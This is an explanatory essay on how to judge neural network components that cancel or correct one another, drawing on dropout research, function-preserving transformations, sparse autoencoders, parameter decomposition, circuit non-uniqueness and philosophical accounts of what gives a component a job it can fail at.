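# Error compensation or division of labour: judging the parts of a neural network that correct one another

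## How one part of a network can correct another

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. The function is made of layers, and *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a textbook section, writes it as f(x) = fₙ(fₙ₋₁(… f₂(f₁(x)))). The first layer turns the input into a list of numbers, each later layer turns the previous layer's list into a new one, and the output layer's list is the network's answer. The layers before the output layer are called hidden layers, and each number in a layer's list belongs to one unit, or neuron. A component is any part of a network that someone singles out for study, such as a single neuron, a whole layer, a named module, or one complete network among several whose answers a larger system combines. A decomposition is a way of dividing the network's computation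 into components.

In trained networks, one component often cancels or corrects part of another's output. The second component may be wrong, and the network may give good answers only as long as the first makes up for it. Or the two may share a task, or a convention about how to express a quantity, and neither is wrong. The apparent error may also exist only because of where an observer drew the line between the components. The network's final answer can be the same in all these cases.

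### Joint training

Corrections of this sort arise so easily because of the way engineers usually train networks. They choose a loss, a single number that measures how far the final output lies from the desired one, and they adjust all the weights at once in whatever direction lowers it. This is joint training. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, presented the method that still underlies it. Their loss is

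E = ½ Σ (y − d)²,

where y is the actual state of an output unit, d is its desired state, and the sum runs over the output units and the training cases. For an output unit, the derivative of E with respect to y is just y − d, the unit's own error. A hidden unit has no d. Its derivative is a sum over the units that it feeds, each term being the derivative at that later unit multiplied by the weight of the connection. So the adjustment to a hidden unit depends on what the rest of the network is doing at that moment, and the states that hidden units ought to have are, as Rumelhart and colleagues put it, "not specified by the task".

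According to the textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, the training data specify what the output layer must produce, and the learning algorithm determines how to use the other layers. The same holds when the components are large. *Language Model Networks* (2025) describes a network of language-model modules that pass one another dense numerical messages. The messages get no direct supervision, so training shapes them only through the final signal.

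### Three pairs of numbers

Suppose a network has to predict the number 10. One component outputs 13, another outputs 7, and the network averages them to get 10. If each component is supposed to predict 10, each is wrong by 3, and the average hides both errors because they cancel out.

A second network has to produce 47, which it does by adding the outputs of its two components, 40 and 7. If we judge each component as a predictor of 47, they are wrong by 7 and by 40, which looks far worse than the first pair. But the same outputs are exactly right if we judge one component on the tens and the other on the units.

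A third network also has to produce 47, and its components output 60 and −13. Neither the sum nor the loss shows whether the −13 is a repair to a component that overshot or a proper contribution. If the two outputs are a and b, and the loss is ½(a + b − 47)², then the derivatives of the loss with respect to a and b are both a + b − 47. This expression is zero for 40 and 7, for 60 and −13, and for every other pair that sums to 47, so training on this loss does not favour one pair over another.

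The same formula shows how a correction can arise. If the components start at 60 and 0, their sum is 13 too high and both derivatives equal 13. With a step size of one half, training lowers each output by 6.5, to 53.5 and −6.5, and the loss falls to zero. Training made the second component negative only because this reduced the error in the sum. If an engineer had held the first component fixed, training would have moved the second to −13.

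An offset is the part of one component's output that another component cancels. The term leaves open whether that part is an error. The offset is 13 in the third pair and 3 in the first, where the other predictor's shortfall removes the surplus in the average. The pair 40 and 7 contains no cancellation, though someone using the wrong standard would still report two errors.

There are three possible verdicts on an offset, and the pair 60 and −13 can illustrate each of them. Suppose first that the left-hand component's job is to output 47 by itself, and that someone has stated this job precisely enough to judge whether the output is right or wrong (a reference specification). Then 60 is 13 too high, and the other component cancels the error in the sum. This is error compensation, and the network has a hidden defect because anyone who reads the left-hand component directly, or reuses it in another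 system, gets 60.

Suppose that a network estimates the weight of the jam in a jar. The full jar weighs 60 grams and the empty jar 13. One component supplies the gross weight, another supplies the deduction for the glass, and both are correct. This is a division of labour. A shared code is similar. The first component might add 13 to every quantity it expresses, and the component that reads it might always subtract 13. The 60 would look wrong to someone who didn't know the code, but the second component would still recover the correct value, 47. Neither arrangement involves a failure, so both receive the same verdict, "shared code or task".

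The remaining verdict is that the apparent error is an artefact of how an analyst decomposed the computation. For example, if a network has a single layer that outputs 47, one analyst might write that output as 60 − 13 and another as 40 + 7. Both sums describe the computation equally well, but only the first contains large opposing terms that look like an error and its correction.

A network can do its whole task by cancellation. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a small network to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical about its midpoint, and after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows it had found a solution with two hidden units. Each hidden unit's weights on mirrored positions were equal in size and opposite in sign. One unit had a weight of 14.2 on the first input and −14.2 on the last. A symmetrical row therefore sends each hidden unit a total of zero, both units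 stay off, and the output unit comes on. The weights on each side of the midpoint are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so only the exact mirror image can balance a given half. The network detects symmetry through this balance, although a person who looked at two mirrored connections separately might think that one was undoing the work of the other.

### The worry about co-adaptation

Researchers noticed that jointly trained parts come to cancel one another before they began to worry about it. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues considered systems that blend the outputs of several "expert" networks in proportions set by a further network. They noted that if the loss compares only the blend with the target, each expert must cancel the residual error that the others leave. They objected that such systems tend to use many experts for every case, and proposed a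 loss that scores each expert against the target separately and then takes the weighted average of the scores. For example, if the target is 10 and two equally weighted experts output 13 and 7, the squared error is 0 under the blended loss and 9 under theirs. On a vowel-recognition task, a variant of this loss led the experts to specialise in different pairs of vowels. But scoring parts separately helps only where each part should produce the whole answer. If one part supplies the 40 in 47 and another supplies the 7, their sum is correct, but separate scoring with equal weights would give them an error of 824.5.

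Two papers on dropout, a training technique, describe such corrections as covering up mistakes. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) and *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) both start from the fact about derivatives set out above, that training changes each unit given what all the other units are doing. Units may therefore, in the later paper's words, "fix up the mistakes of the other units". Both papers call the result complex co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only alongside several specific others.

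The argument against this kind of correction is that it can lead to overfitting, where a network does well on its training examples and worse on new ones. When there are few examples, many settings of the weights fit them almost perfectly, and some of the relationships the network learns are accidents of the sample. Units tuned to one another on those examples may depend on such accidents. Suppose the component that outputs −13 responds to a speck that happened to appear in every training image that caused the overshoot. If a new image causes the overshoot but has no speck, the correction is missing and the network answers 60. Srivastava and colleagues compare this with conspiracies, arguing that ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot in which fifty people must all play their parts, at least when conditions differ from those of the rehearsal.

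Dropout works against this by omitting each hidden unit with some probability, typically one half, every time the network is trained on an example. The training procedure computes the output and the weight changes on the thinned network that remains. A unit that is useful only in combination with one other unit will often have to work without it, so training pushes it towards something useful in many contexts. A network with n hidden units has 2ⁿ possible thinned versions, all sharing the same weights. After training, the engineer restores every unit and multiplies its outgoing weights by the probability with which it was kept, so that the expected signal stays the same.

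Hinton and colleagues tested the technique on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. The best published result for a plain network was 160 errors. The technique reduced this to about 130, and to about 110 when they also dropped a fifth of the input pixels. They reported that the features in the first layer looked like strokes, while those from ordinary training were hard to interpret.

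### What the success of dropout leaves open

None of this shows that every correction is a fault, and the dropout papers don't claim that it is. Dropout is meant to prevent large co-adaptations. Srivastava and colleagues allow that a unit may work with a small number of others, and they expect units in a layer to keep doing different things. They present their account of how dropout prevents co-adaptation as a hypothesis.

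The paper's most direct evidence can also be read as either error compensation or division of labour. It compares two autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their own input) with 256 hidden units each, one trained with dropout and one without. The dropout network's units seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots, while the other network's units did not seem to detect anything meaningful individually. Yet the two networks had similar reconstruction errors on test images, so on that measure the co-adapted units did no worse for depending on one another. To call their individual outputs mistakes, one would need to know what each unit should have detected, and the paper has no standard for that beyond how the features look.

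A further difficulty is that dropout does not measure error in a component. Helmbold and Long (2016), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, define the quantity that dropout minimises as the expected squared error over all patterns of omission, with the surviving outputs doubled when the omission probability is one half. If two components output 40 and 7 and the target is 47, the doubled sum is 94 when both survive, 80 when only the first does, 14 when only the second does, and 0 when neither does. The average squared error is 1,649. For 60 and −13 it is 3,769, so dropout penalises that pair more heavily, whether the −13 corrects an error or subtracts the weight of a jar. For two components that each output 23.5 it is 1,104.5, so dropout favours two equal halves over a correct division into tens and units. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion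 from its theorems: dropout strongly penalises large weights whose contributions often have opposite signs, and where the signs usually agree, it encourages the smaller weights to grow and take a larger share of the output.

In networks with hidden layers, even dropout's pressure against opposite signs is unreliable. Helmbold and Long prove that dropout training can itself produce negative weights on simple data where the right output is just the sum of the inputs, and they remark that this arguably counts as co-adaptation. Dropout may also help for reasons other than reducing co-adaptation. Some researchers regard it as a way of averaging many networks with little computation, and *Understanding Dropout as an Optimization Trick* (2018) argues that part of the benefit comes from its effect on optimisation. If either explanation is even partly right, the improvement on test data is weaker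 evidence that co-adaptation is harmful than it first appears.

More recent practice points the same way. Developers of large language models have been leaving dropout out of pretraining, the long first stage of training on text. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tested this on models that see their data only once. Models trained without dropout did better at predicting text, on a test of grammar and, after further training, at answering questions. Those that were large enough were also easier to edit afterwards. The paper suggests that this is because dropout limits co-adaptation indiscriminately and so leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact. This conjecture is interesting because Srivastava and colleagues had thought copying a poor way for a network to protect itself against dropout. It is less surprising that dropout did not help, since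 the 2014 experiments had already found that, for a given network, the gain from dropout rises with the amount of data up to a point and then declines.

To judge a case in which one part of a network offsets another, an investigator has to settle several questions in order. The first is whether the parts are real divisions of the network, since a supposed error in a component means little if the component exists only in the analyst's diagram. The second is what gives the component a job it can fail at, and how to state that job so that a test could show the failure. The investigator can then measure how much of one part's output another cancels. The next step is to intervene, either by replacing a part and retraining the rest or by removing a part and watching the response. In language models, the remaining parts may shift and partly restore the behaviour, an effect known as self-repair.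 The investigator then changes the network's operating conditions to find out whether the arrangement still holds, and only after that decides whether the offset is a defect, a shared code or task, or an artefact.

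## Checking that the components are real parts of the computation

A two-step network that computes h = 2x and then y = h/2 returns whatever number it receives. Someone who looks at the steps separately might report that the first wrongly doubles its input and the second corrects the mistake. For x = 5, h is 10 and the output is 5, which seems to support the report.

But we can multiply the first weight by any nonzero number c and divide the second by c. The steps become h = 2cx and y = h/(2c), and y still equals x for every input. With c = ½, the first step leaves x unchanged, so there is nothing to correct. With c = 3, it multiplies x by six. With c = −½, it reverses the sign of x, and the second step reverses it back. A change to the weights that leaves the output the same for every input is called a function-preserving transformation. The description of the second step as repairing a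 wrong doubling fits only the network with c = 1, though all these networks compute the same function, so it does not state a fact about the network alone.

The trained network does have a weight of 2, whatever weights other networks have, and h is 10 when x is 5. But the word "wrongly" implies that h should equal x, and nothing in the network makes x the correct value for h. The final output is correct for every c, and the loss depends only on the final output, so neither determines what h should be, and the comparison with x comes from the observer.

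An outside fact could also determine the correct value of h. Suppose x is a distance in metres and an engineer logs h as that distance. The log then shows 10 metres for a distance of 5, and rescaling the weights changes what it shows, so c matters. Or suppose a third part of the system reads h and sounds an alarm when h exceeds 8, which was meant to warn of distances over 8 metres. It will instead sound at distances over 4 metres. If the alarm can't be changed, the first step's output is too large for it. But if the alarm is also a trained part, a wider transformation can multiply its threshold by c as well and leave the whole system's behaviour unchanged. A part that reads h, or a reader, therefore determines the correct value of h only when something keeps that reader fixed, such as a design or another team's reliance on it. Even if every reader is adjustable, when one halves h and another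 uses h unchanged, the second gets twice what the first gets, whatever c is. That disagreement is real, although it doesn't show which reader is at fault.

If a claim that a component makes an error changes under a transformation that preserves the network's function, the claim needs an outside commitment about the intermediate value. A claim that doesn't change under such transformations may still fail because it lacks a standard for judging error.

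### Rescaling, changes of basis and sums

Most networks contain nonlinear units, which restrict this freedom but do not remove it. A common kind, the ReLU, outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. The equation can fail when c is negative. If c = −1 and z = 2, the left side is 0 and the right side is −2. Because a unit's scale can be changed in this way, saying that it should output 47 instead of 60 requires a further assumption that fixes the scale. This rescaling does not change which inputs turn a unit on, so one can still object that a supposed cat detector is on for pictures without cats.

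The freedom is greater in transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token of text, called the residual stream, and its components add their outputs to that list. One kind of component, the attention head, moves information between token positions. Its value matrix W_V turns the list at each source position into a shorter one, the head takes a weighted average of these shorter lists, and its output matrix W_O turns the average into a list long enough to add to the stream. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that only the product of the two matrices affects the network's output. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) states as a lemma that an engineer may apply any invertible change of basis to the values if the output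 matrix undoes it.

A head with two value channels shows how a change of basis can affect a claim of error. Suppose the channels carry 60 and −13, and the output matrix adds them to give 47. If we change the basis so that the first channel carries the sum and the second stays the same, the channels carry 47 and −13, and the matching output matrix uses only the first. The head still contributes 47, and the two versions give the same output for every other input too. But the second channel corrects an overshoot in the first only in the original basis.

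A head's queries and keys can similarly be changed without affecting where it attends. The head scores each pair of positions by multiplying a query by a key, so scaling all its queries by c and all its keys by 1/c leaves the scores unchanged. Many current models encode word order by rotating queries and keys, which restricts the changes that preserve the scores. According to *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026), the changes still allowed are a rotation and a positive rescaling within each pair of coordinates. The paper describes heads by their combined query-key and value-output matrices, because these stay the same under the permitted changes of basis.

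Some common measurements change under rescaling even though the function does not. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that when a head's queries and keys are rescaled in opposite directions, their gradients also scale in opposite directions, so a ranking of heads by gradient size may change. The same happens in the two-step network, y = vwx, where the derivative of the loss with respect to the first weight, w, is vx times the output's error signal. This derivative is half of x times the signal when w = 2 and v = ½, but a quarter when w = 4 and v = ¼. Anyone who ranked parts by gradient would conclude that the first step had become less important. The two versions would also learn differently, so c matters to an engineer who plans further training, even though it does not affect the present output.

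*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes that cosine similarities between vectors inside different heads depend on each head's basis, whereas the subspaces that the heads occupy in the residual stream do not. To show that one head opposes another, an investigator should compare what they add to the stream, where both outputs are in the same coordinates.

These equalities hold in exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) warns that a change of basis between values and outputs can alter results once the new weights are stored at the model's usual precision. Values can also be too large to store. The largest finite number in the common 16-bit floating-point format is 65,504. If c is 50,000, the two-step network turns an input of 1 into an h of 100,000, which the format cannot hold. The number format is then an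 outside commitment about h, and an engineer can reasonably call the first step too large.

If a network adds f₁ and f₂, we can also replace them with f₁ + g and f₂ − g without changing the total. With the 40 and 7 of the earlier example, a g of 20 gives 60 and −13. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) notes that in transformers, adding up the heads' contributions erases the difference between any two sets of contributions with the same total. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) observes that one can split a head linearly in any proportion. A head that contributes 47 could therefore become one head that contributes three times as much, 141, and another that contributes −94, and the pair would look like a mistake and its repair.

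This works only if the components can compute g. They can if g is a constant, because bias terms can absorb it, which is also why an engineer can remove constant biases from the members of an ensemble. But if the component that computes f₁ sees only the current word, and g depends on a word ten places back, that component cannot output f₁ + g, so no network of the same design can be split that way. The network's design therefore gives a reason to prefer one split over another, even though the sum doesn't determine the split.

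### Neurons, heads and learned features

An analyst also has to choose units before transforming anything, and the obvious ones are unreliable. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research into how networks compute their outputs internally, covers attempts to divide networks into neurons, attention heads and layers. Single neurons and single heads often respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Some representations seem to extend over several layers, and experiments that edit one layer at a time suggest that dividing a network by layer is too coarse.

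Treating the wrong unit as a component can make a network appear to be correcting errors. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, other neurons may subtract its response to cars when the task is to find cats. Someone who has labelled it the cat neuron will count each response to a car as an error and each subtraction as a repair. Those errors result from the label, and a group of neurons taken together might detect cats without any.

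Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such groups. These are small networks that learn to rebuild one layer's activity from a large dictionary of patterns, called latents, using only a few at a time. The reconstruction is imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which replacing activity in GPT-4 with a reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million latents raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. An investigator who finds a discrepancy in the reconstructed activity therefore has to rule out the autoencoder as its cause.

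The latents also depend on the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained autoencoders on the dictionaries of other autoencoders. They found that the dictionaries were incomplete and that latents from a large dictionary often break down into combinations of latents from a smaller one. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, mention a latent for Einstein that pointed in a similar direction to latents for physics, for German things and for famous people. A large dictionary might describe a sentence about Einstein's violin with the Einstein latent, while a smaller one might need the physics latent and another to offset the excess it adds. The physics latent would then look like a mistake, because the sentence isn't about physics. Leask and colleagues advise choosing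 the dictionary size to suit the task, or looking for better units by other means.

### Decomposing the parameters

Braun and colleagues tried other means. Latents describe the numbers that pass through a network, whereas they wanted to divide up the weights that do the computing. They treat all the weights as one long list and look for several lists of the same length, called parameter components, that add up to it. One component can have entries in many neurons, heads and layers. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, has three criteria:

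- Faithfulness: the components must sum to the original network's parameters.
- Minimality: as few components as possible should be enough to reproduce the network's output on any given input.
- Simplicity: each component should involve as little machinery as possible. In practice this means that it should span few layers, and that its matrix in each layer should have low rank (a matrix of rank one responds to a single pattern and writes a single pattern).

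To learn the components, the method estimates from gradients how much each one matters to the output for a given input. It adds up only the components with the highest estimates and runs the network with that sum in place of the full weights. Training adjusts the components to bring this reduced network's output closer to the original's. One penalty keeps the sum of all components close to the original weights, and another discourages high-rank components.

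Braun and colleagues tested this on toy networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One had to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons, so each neuron served several functions. Such a network contains many contributions to the wrong output when examined one neuron at a time, but the method still found a component for each function. In another network, with 25 neurons in each of two layers, it found components that ran through both layers, though more of them mixed two functions.

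Two opposed parts could turn out to be one if components can span layers. Suppose an early layer contributes 60 and a later layer contributes −13, always on the same inputs, and neither contribution has any other use. Divided by layer, the network contains an overshoot and a correction. Parameter decomposition can also put both sets of weights into one component that contributes 47. Faithfulness does not decide between the two versions, because the weights have the same sum in both, and the total rank is also the same. Minimality favours the joined version, because it needs only one active component for each of these inputs instead of two. If the network also used the −13 on inputs where the 60 was absent, the joined component would include weights that those inputs did not need, and the criteria would give some reason to keep the parts separate.

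Later versions replaced the gradient estimate with a direct test of removal. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) calls a part causally important on an input to the extent that one cannot remove it without changing the output. It uses small rank-one parts and proposes grouping those that tend to be active together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds the stricter requirement that one can remove the unimportant parts in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage.

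This requirement matters, for example, when two parts cancel each other. Suppose the rest of a network contributes 47, part A contributes 13 and part B contributes −13. The output is 47 whether both parts are present or both are removed, but it is 34 with only A removed and 60 with only B removed. A test that removed all the supposedly unimportant parts at once could discard A and B together, and the analyst would never learn that they opposed each other. The stricter test marks both as important. If the analyst then joins them into one component, that component contributes nothing on this input and counts as unimportant, so the verdict depends on how the weights are grouped.

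The stricter requirement also rules out a decomposition, described by Bushnaq and colleagues in their 2026 paper, that satisfies the weaker test perfectly but explains nothing. It has one component for each training input, which reproduces the network's output on that input and is treated as unimportant on all others. One more component makes the total equal the original weights. The result is a lookup table that one can construct without looking at how the network computes its outputs.

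Their experiments applied parameter decomposition as a whole-model method beyond toy networks for the first time, though only to a small language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its weight matrices into 38,912 parts. About 10,000 of these remained in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each position in a text. Parts of the attention layers typically spanned several heads, so an offset between two heads could occur within a single part. Removing supposedly unimportant parts at random raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84. But a 320-step search for the most damaging combination of these parts changed the output drastically, so the claim that a part plays no role on an input is still weak evidence here.

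Parameter decomposition also depends on the analyst's choices. Its developers regard the method of grouping parts as untuned, and it considers only parts that are active at the same position in the text, so it would miss an overshoot at one word that is corrected at the next. Braun and colleagues also concede that their simplicity criterion depends on where the layers lie, so the same computation may count as more complex when it is spread over two layers. Even the weight of 2 in the two-step network affects the penalty. In practice the method penalises a power of each matrix's singular values, which for single weights are just their sizes. If the power is ½, the penalty is about 2.12 for the weights 2 and ½, and 2 for the weights 1 and 1.

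Investigating a particular offset may not require decomposing the whole model. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) presents a version of decomposition that targets only the mechanisms behind a chosen set of inputs and needs much less compute. The inputs on which the offset appears would be a natural choice.

### How many explanations fit one network

All of these methods would be easier to trust if the accepted tests of an explanation could narrow the candidates to one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether the tests do this, using networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. Their main example had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

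They followed two strategies that researchers use on larger models. In the first, they listed the network's circuits, meaning subsets of its neurons and connections that link inputs to output, and ran each one with everything else removed. A circuit passed if it still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit that passed, they looked for every way to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the neurons' activity. They found that 85 circuits passed, with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in all.

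In the second strategy, they began with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. They matched the algorithm's intermediate values to groups of neurons, then replaced those neurons' activity with the activity they had on other inputs and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

XOR can be computed with or without a correction. A network might compute OR, which gives 1 when both inputs are 1, and then subtract AND to remove the unwanted 1. Alternatively, one part might detect "first input only", another "second input only", and a third might add their outputs. The OR part of the first algorithm seems to be wrong on one input in four, while no part of the second overshoots. Evidence that fits both algorithms therefore doesn't show that one part of the network is correcting another's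 mistake.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, up to about four gates, but did not bring them down to one.

Some of the 45,543 circuits presumably differ only by a connection that has no effect, so the network probably has fewer than 45,543 substantially different explanations. The circuit test also has a known weakness, since a circuit can do the task alone without being what the full network relies on. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would require a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out. Still, the finding that two algorithms both passed a perfect test of intervention does not depend on how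 circuits are counted.

In 2025 it was an open question whether this carries over to large models, and results since then are mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different but functionally interchangeable circuits in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. This suggests that some of the variety comes from how the search algorithm picks among equivalent circuits. A claim of error that depends on which circuit the algorithm picked would be an artefact. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. In one of the paper's studies, two standard ways of disabling neurons, setting their activity to zero and replacing it with activity from other inputs,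 gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

Separately trained networks also vary. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 small recurrent networks that all tracked, without error, whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. The smallest set of units that carried this information, by a fixed standard, had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. So a verdict about one network may not hold for another, even if the two have the same behaviour and design.

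### One true decomposition or several

Researchers disagree about what the failure of neurons, heads and latents shows. Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim of decomposition as carving a network "at its joints", that is, into its natural parts. On this view, the failure shows that the field has not found those parts yet. Braun and colleagues similarly write that a neuron-by-neuron description can be perfectly accurate and still miss the network's underlying structure. The toy experiments give the view some support, because the method recovered structure that its developers had identified independently. But researchers do not always commit to the view firmly. Sharkey and colleagues accept that even confused concepts can be useful in practice, and Bushnaq and colleagues remark in a footnote of their 2026 paper that one would first have to accept that such "ground truth" mechanisms exist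 outside toy networks.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one correct decomposition. They point to the life sciences, where researchers can treat a neuron's firing as a simple step in one explanation and as a mechanism made of ion channels that open and close in another. Neither level is more real, and which one matters depends on what the researcher wants to do. They recommend judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. If this form of explanatory pluralism is right, getting different latents from large and small dictionaries is not in itself a sign of failure.

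The pluralist's examples don't quite cover the XOR result. Explanations in terms of ion channels and firing neurons are compatible, because one fills in the details of the other. Méloux and colleagues held the goal and the kind of simplification fixed, and still found explanations that contradict each other about which algorithm the network runs. A pluralist can reply that the goal was too modest, because the two algorithms are equally good for predicting four outputs and it doesn't matter which one we choose. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar reply, and compare the situation with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different things and predict the same results. But this won't satisfy someone who wants to know what the network does, beyond what it will output, and it is unclear whether any finite set of experiments could.

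A more pressing worry is that if analysts may choose the decomposition, they seem able to choose whether a component counts as faulty. They could clear the component that outputs 60 of error by grouping it with the one that outputs −13 and treating the pair as a single component. If a layer outputs 47, they could write that output as 60 − 13 and say the layer contains an error. Pluralism about decompositions would then make every verdict of error arbitrary.

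Choosing a purpose does not determine the results of experiments. Suppose one engineer wants to reuse the left-hand component in another system, and a colleague will only ever run the original network as a whole. The first engineer has to draw a boundary where she intends to cut, and can predict that the new system will receive 60, while her colleague can draw the boundary around both components and predict 47. Either prediction could have turned out false, and neither engineer has grounds to deny the other's. They divide the network differently because they will do different things to it. Designers who give a network named modules with fixed connections also divide it according to what they may do to it, since they have already settled where they may later swap parts.

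Some decompositions also fail for any serious purpose. The lookup table fails on the first new input. Splitting one layer's 47 into 60 and −13 is harmless but useless. One could equally write 1,000 − 953, and if no input ever uses one term without the other, neither version predicts anything that the plain 47 does not. An analyst who claims from such a split that the layer is correcting its own error has no prediction to support the claim.

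Two decompositions may serve the stated purpose equally well and still disagree about the error. The error is then an artefact of decomposition as far as that purpose goes, and the investigator should say so. Investigators may also be tempted to pick the purpose after seeing which boundary gives the answer they prefer, so it is safer to write down the purpose and the parts before measuring anything. The engineer who plans to reuse the left-hand component now knows where to measure, but to call the 60 an error, she also needs a reason to think the component was supposed to output 47.

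## What gives a component a job it can fail at

The engineer can measure the 60, but she can't learn from that measurement what the component was supposed to output. Philosophers call what a thing is supposed to do its function, but in mathematics a network's function is only the mapping from its inputs to its outputs. "Job" is a clearer word here for what a component is supposed to do and can fail to do.

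Philosophers have several accounts of what gives a component its job, and a simple example makes them easier to compare. Suppose a network reports the outdoor temperature. Its first component, the estimator, receives a signal from a sensor and always outputs a number 3 degrees above the actual temperature. Its second component, the reader, subtracts 3 and outputs the network's answer. On a 20-degree day, the estimator outputs 23 and the network answers 20. Two people can agree on all of this, including where one component ends and the other begins, and still disagree about whether the 23 is an error.

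### What designers and users intend

Kitchen scales that show 3 grams when empty are faulty, because their maker meant them to show zero. If an engineer designed the estimator to output the temperature in degrees, 23 is an error in the same way, and the network gives good answers only because the reader compensates for it.

But engineers who train all the parts of a network jointly rarely intend anything so specific. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque networks get no jobs from anyone's intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work. The paper replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but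 they meant the concrete to withstand the sea. The paper holds that this intention gave the minerals the job of forming the structures, because that is how they contributed to the intended result.

The same account applies to networks. A system's deployment function, as the paper calls it, is to do whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A component's job is whatever it does that contributes to that function. People use our network to report the temperature, and the estimator contributes by outputting the temperature plus 3. If it output 20 on a 20-degree day, the reader would turn that into 17. Its job that day is therefore to output 23, and it succeeds.

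The direct and indirect versions can conflict. Suppose an engineer designed the estimator to output degrees, found the whole network accurate, and released it. An output of 23 is then an error under her plan for the estimator but a correct contribution under her plan for the whole network. Which plan matters depends on whether anyone relies on the estimator's output alone, and engineers can settle this in advance by writing a contract for each module.

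On the paper's account of deployment functions, a component malfunctions when it fails to make its characteristic contribution. If the estimator outputs 25 on a 20-degree day and the network therefore answers 22, the estimator has malfunctioned. But an offset that has always been there is part of the characteristic contribution, so it doesn't count as a malfunction on this account as long as people use only the network's final answer.

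People may begin to use the network differently. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives the example of Play-Doh, which was a wallpaper cleaner until children began to play with it. If someone connects a wall display directly to the estimator, people will use the estimator as a thermometer and read 23 on a 20-degree day. The estimator then has a second job, which it fails at every day, although its weights have not changed.

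### Causal roles and the claim of teleofunctional capacities

In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed a notion of function that doesn't depend on intentions. An analyst picks a capacity of the whole system, and a part's function is what it contributes to that capacity. *Functions Drives Structural Development* describes functions in this sense as merely causal roles and distinguishes them from "teleofunctions", which involve a purpose.

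If the chosen capacity is reporting the temperature, the estimator's role is to supply the temperature plus 3 and the reader's role is to subtract 3, so the two appear to divide the labour. The same analysis also applies when something goes wrong. An estimator that outputs 25 on a 20-degree day contributes to a different capacity, that of reporting a temperature 2 degrees too high, and nothing in its causal role counts against it. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* makes this complaint about Cummins functions. The analyst may insist that the capacity of interest is answering correctly, but the causal analysis doesn't supply that preference for correct answers. On this account, the estimator's usual output of 23 on a 20-degree day is neither an error nor a success.

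Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, makes a stronger claim about trained networks. Rabiza argues that engineers can explain a network as biologists explain an organism, by finding its parts, working out what each does and showing how together they produce the behaviour. Partly to answer the possible objection that networks are only abstract mathematics, Rabiza adds that they are "teleofunctional mechanisms", defined by their purposes, and that their components' coordinated activities constitute their teleofunctional capacities. If so, each component seems to have a purpose it could fail to serve.

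Whether the 23 is such a failure depends on the purpose. Rabiza draws on Gualtiero Piccinini's account, in which the purpose of a computing system is to transform values according to a rule. In a network, training determines that rule. The estimator has learned to output the temperature plus 3, so it follows its rule when it outputs 23. It would break the rule if a damaged memory cell made it output 25. We can use this standard to detect a fault in the machine that runs the network, but not to show that training produced a bad rule.

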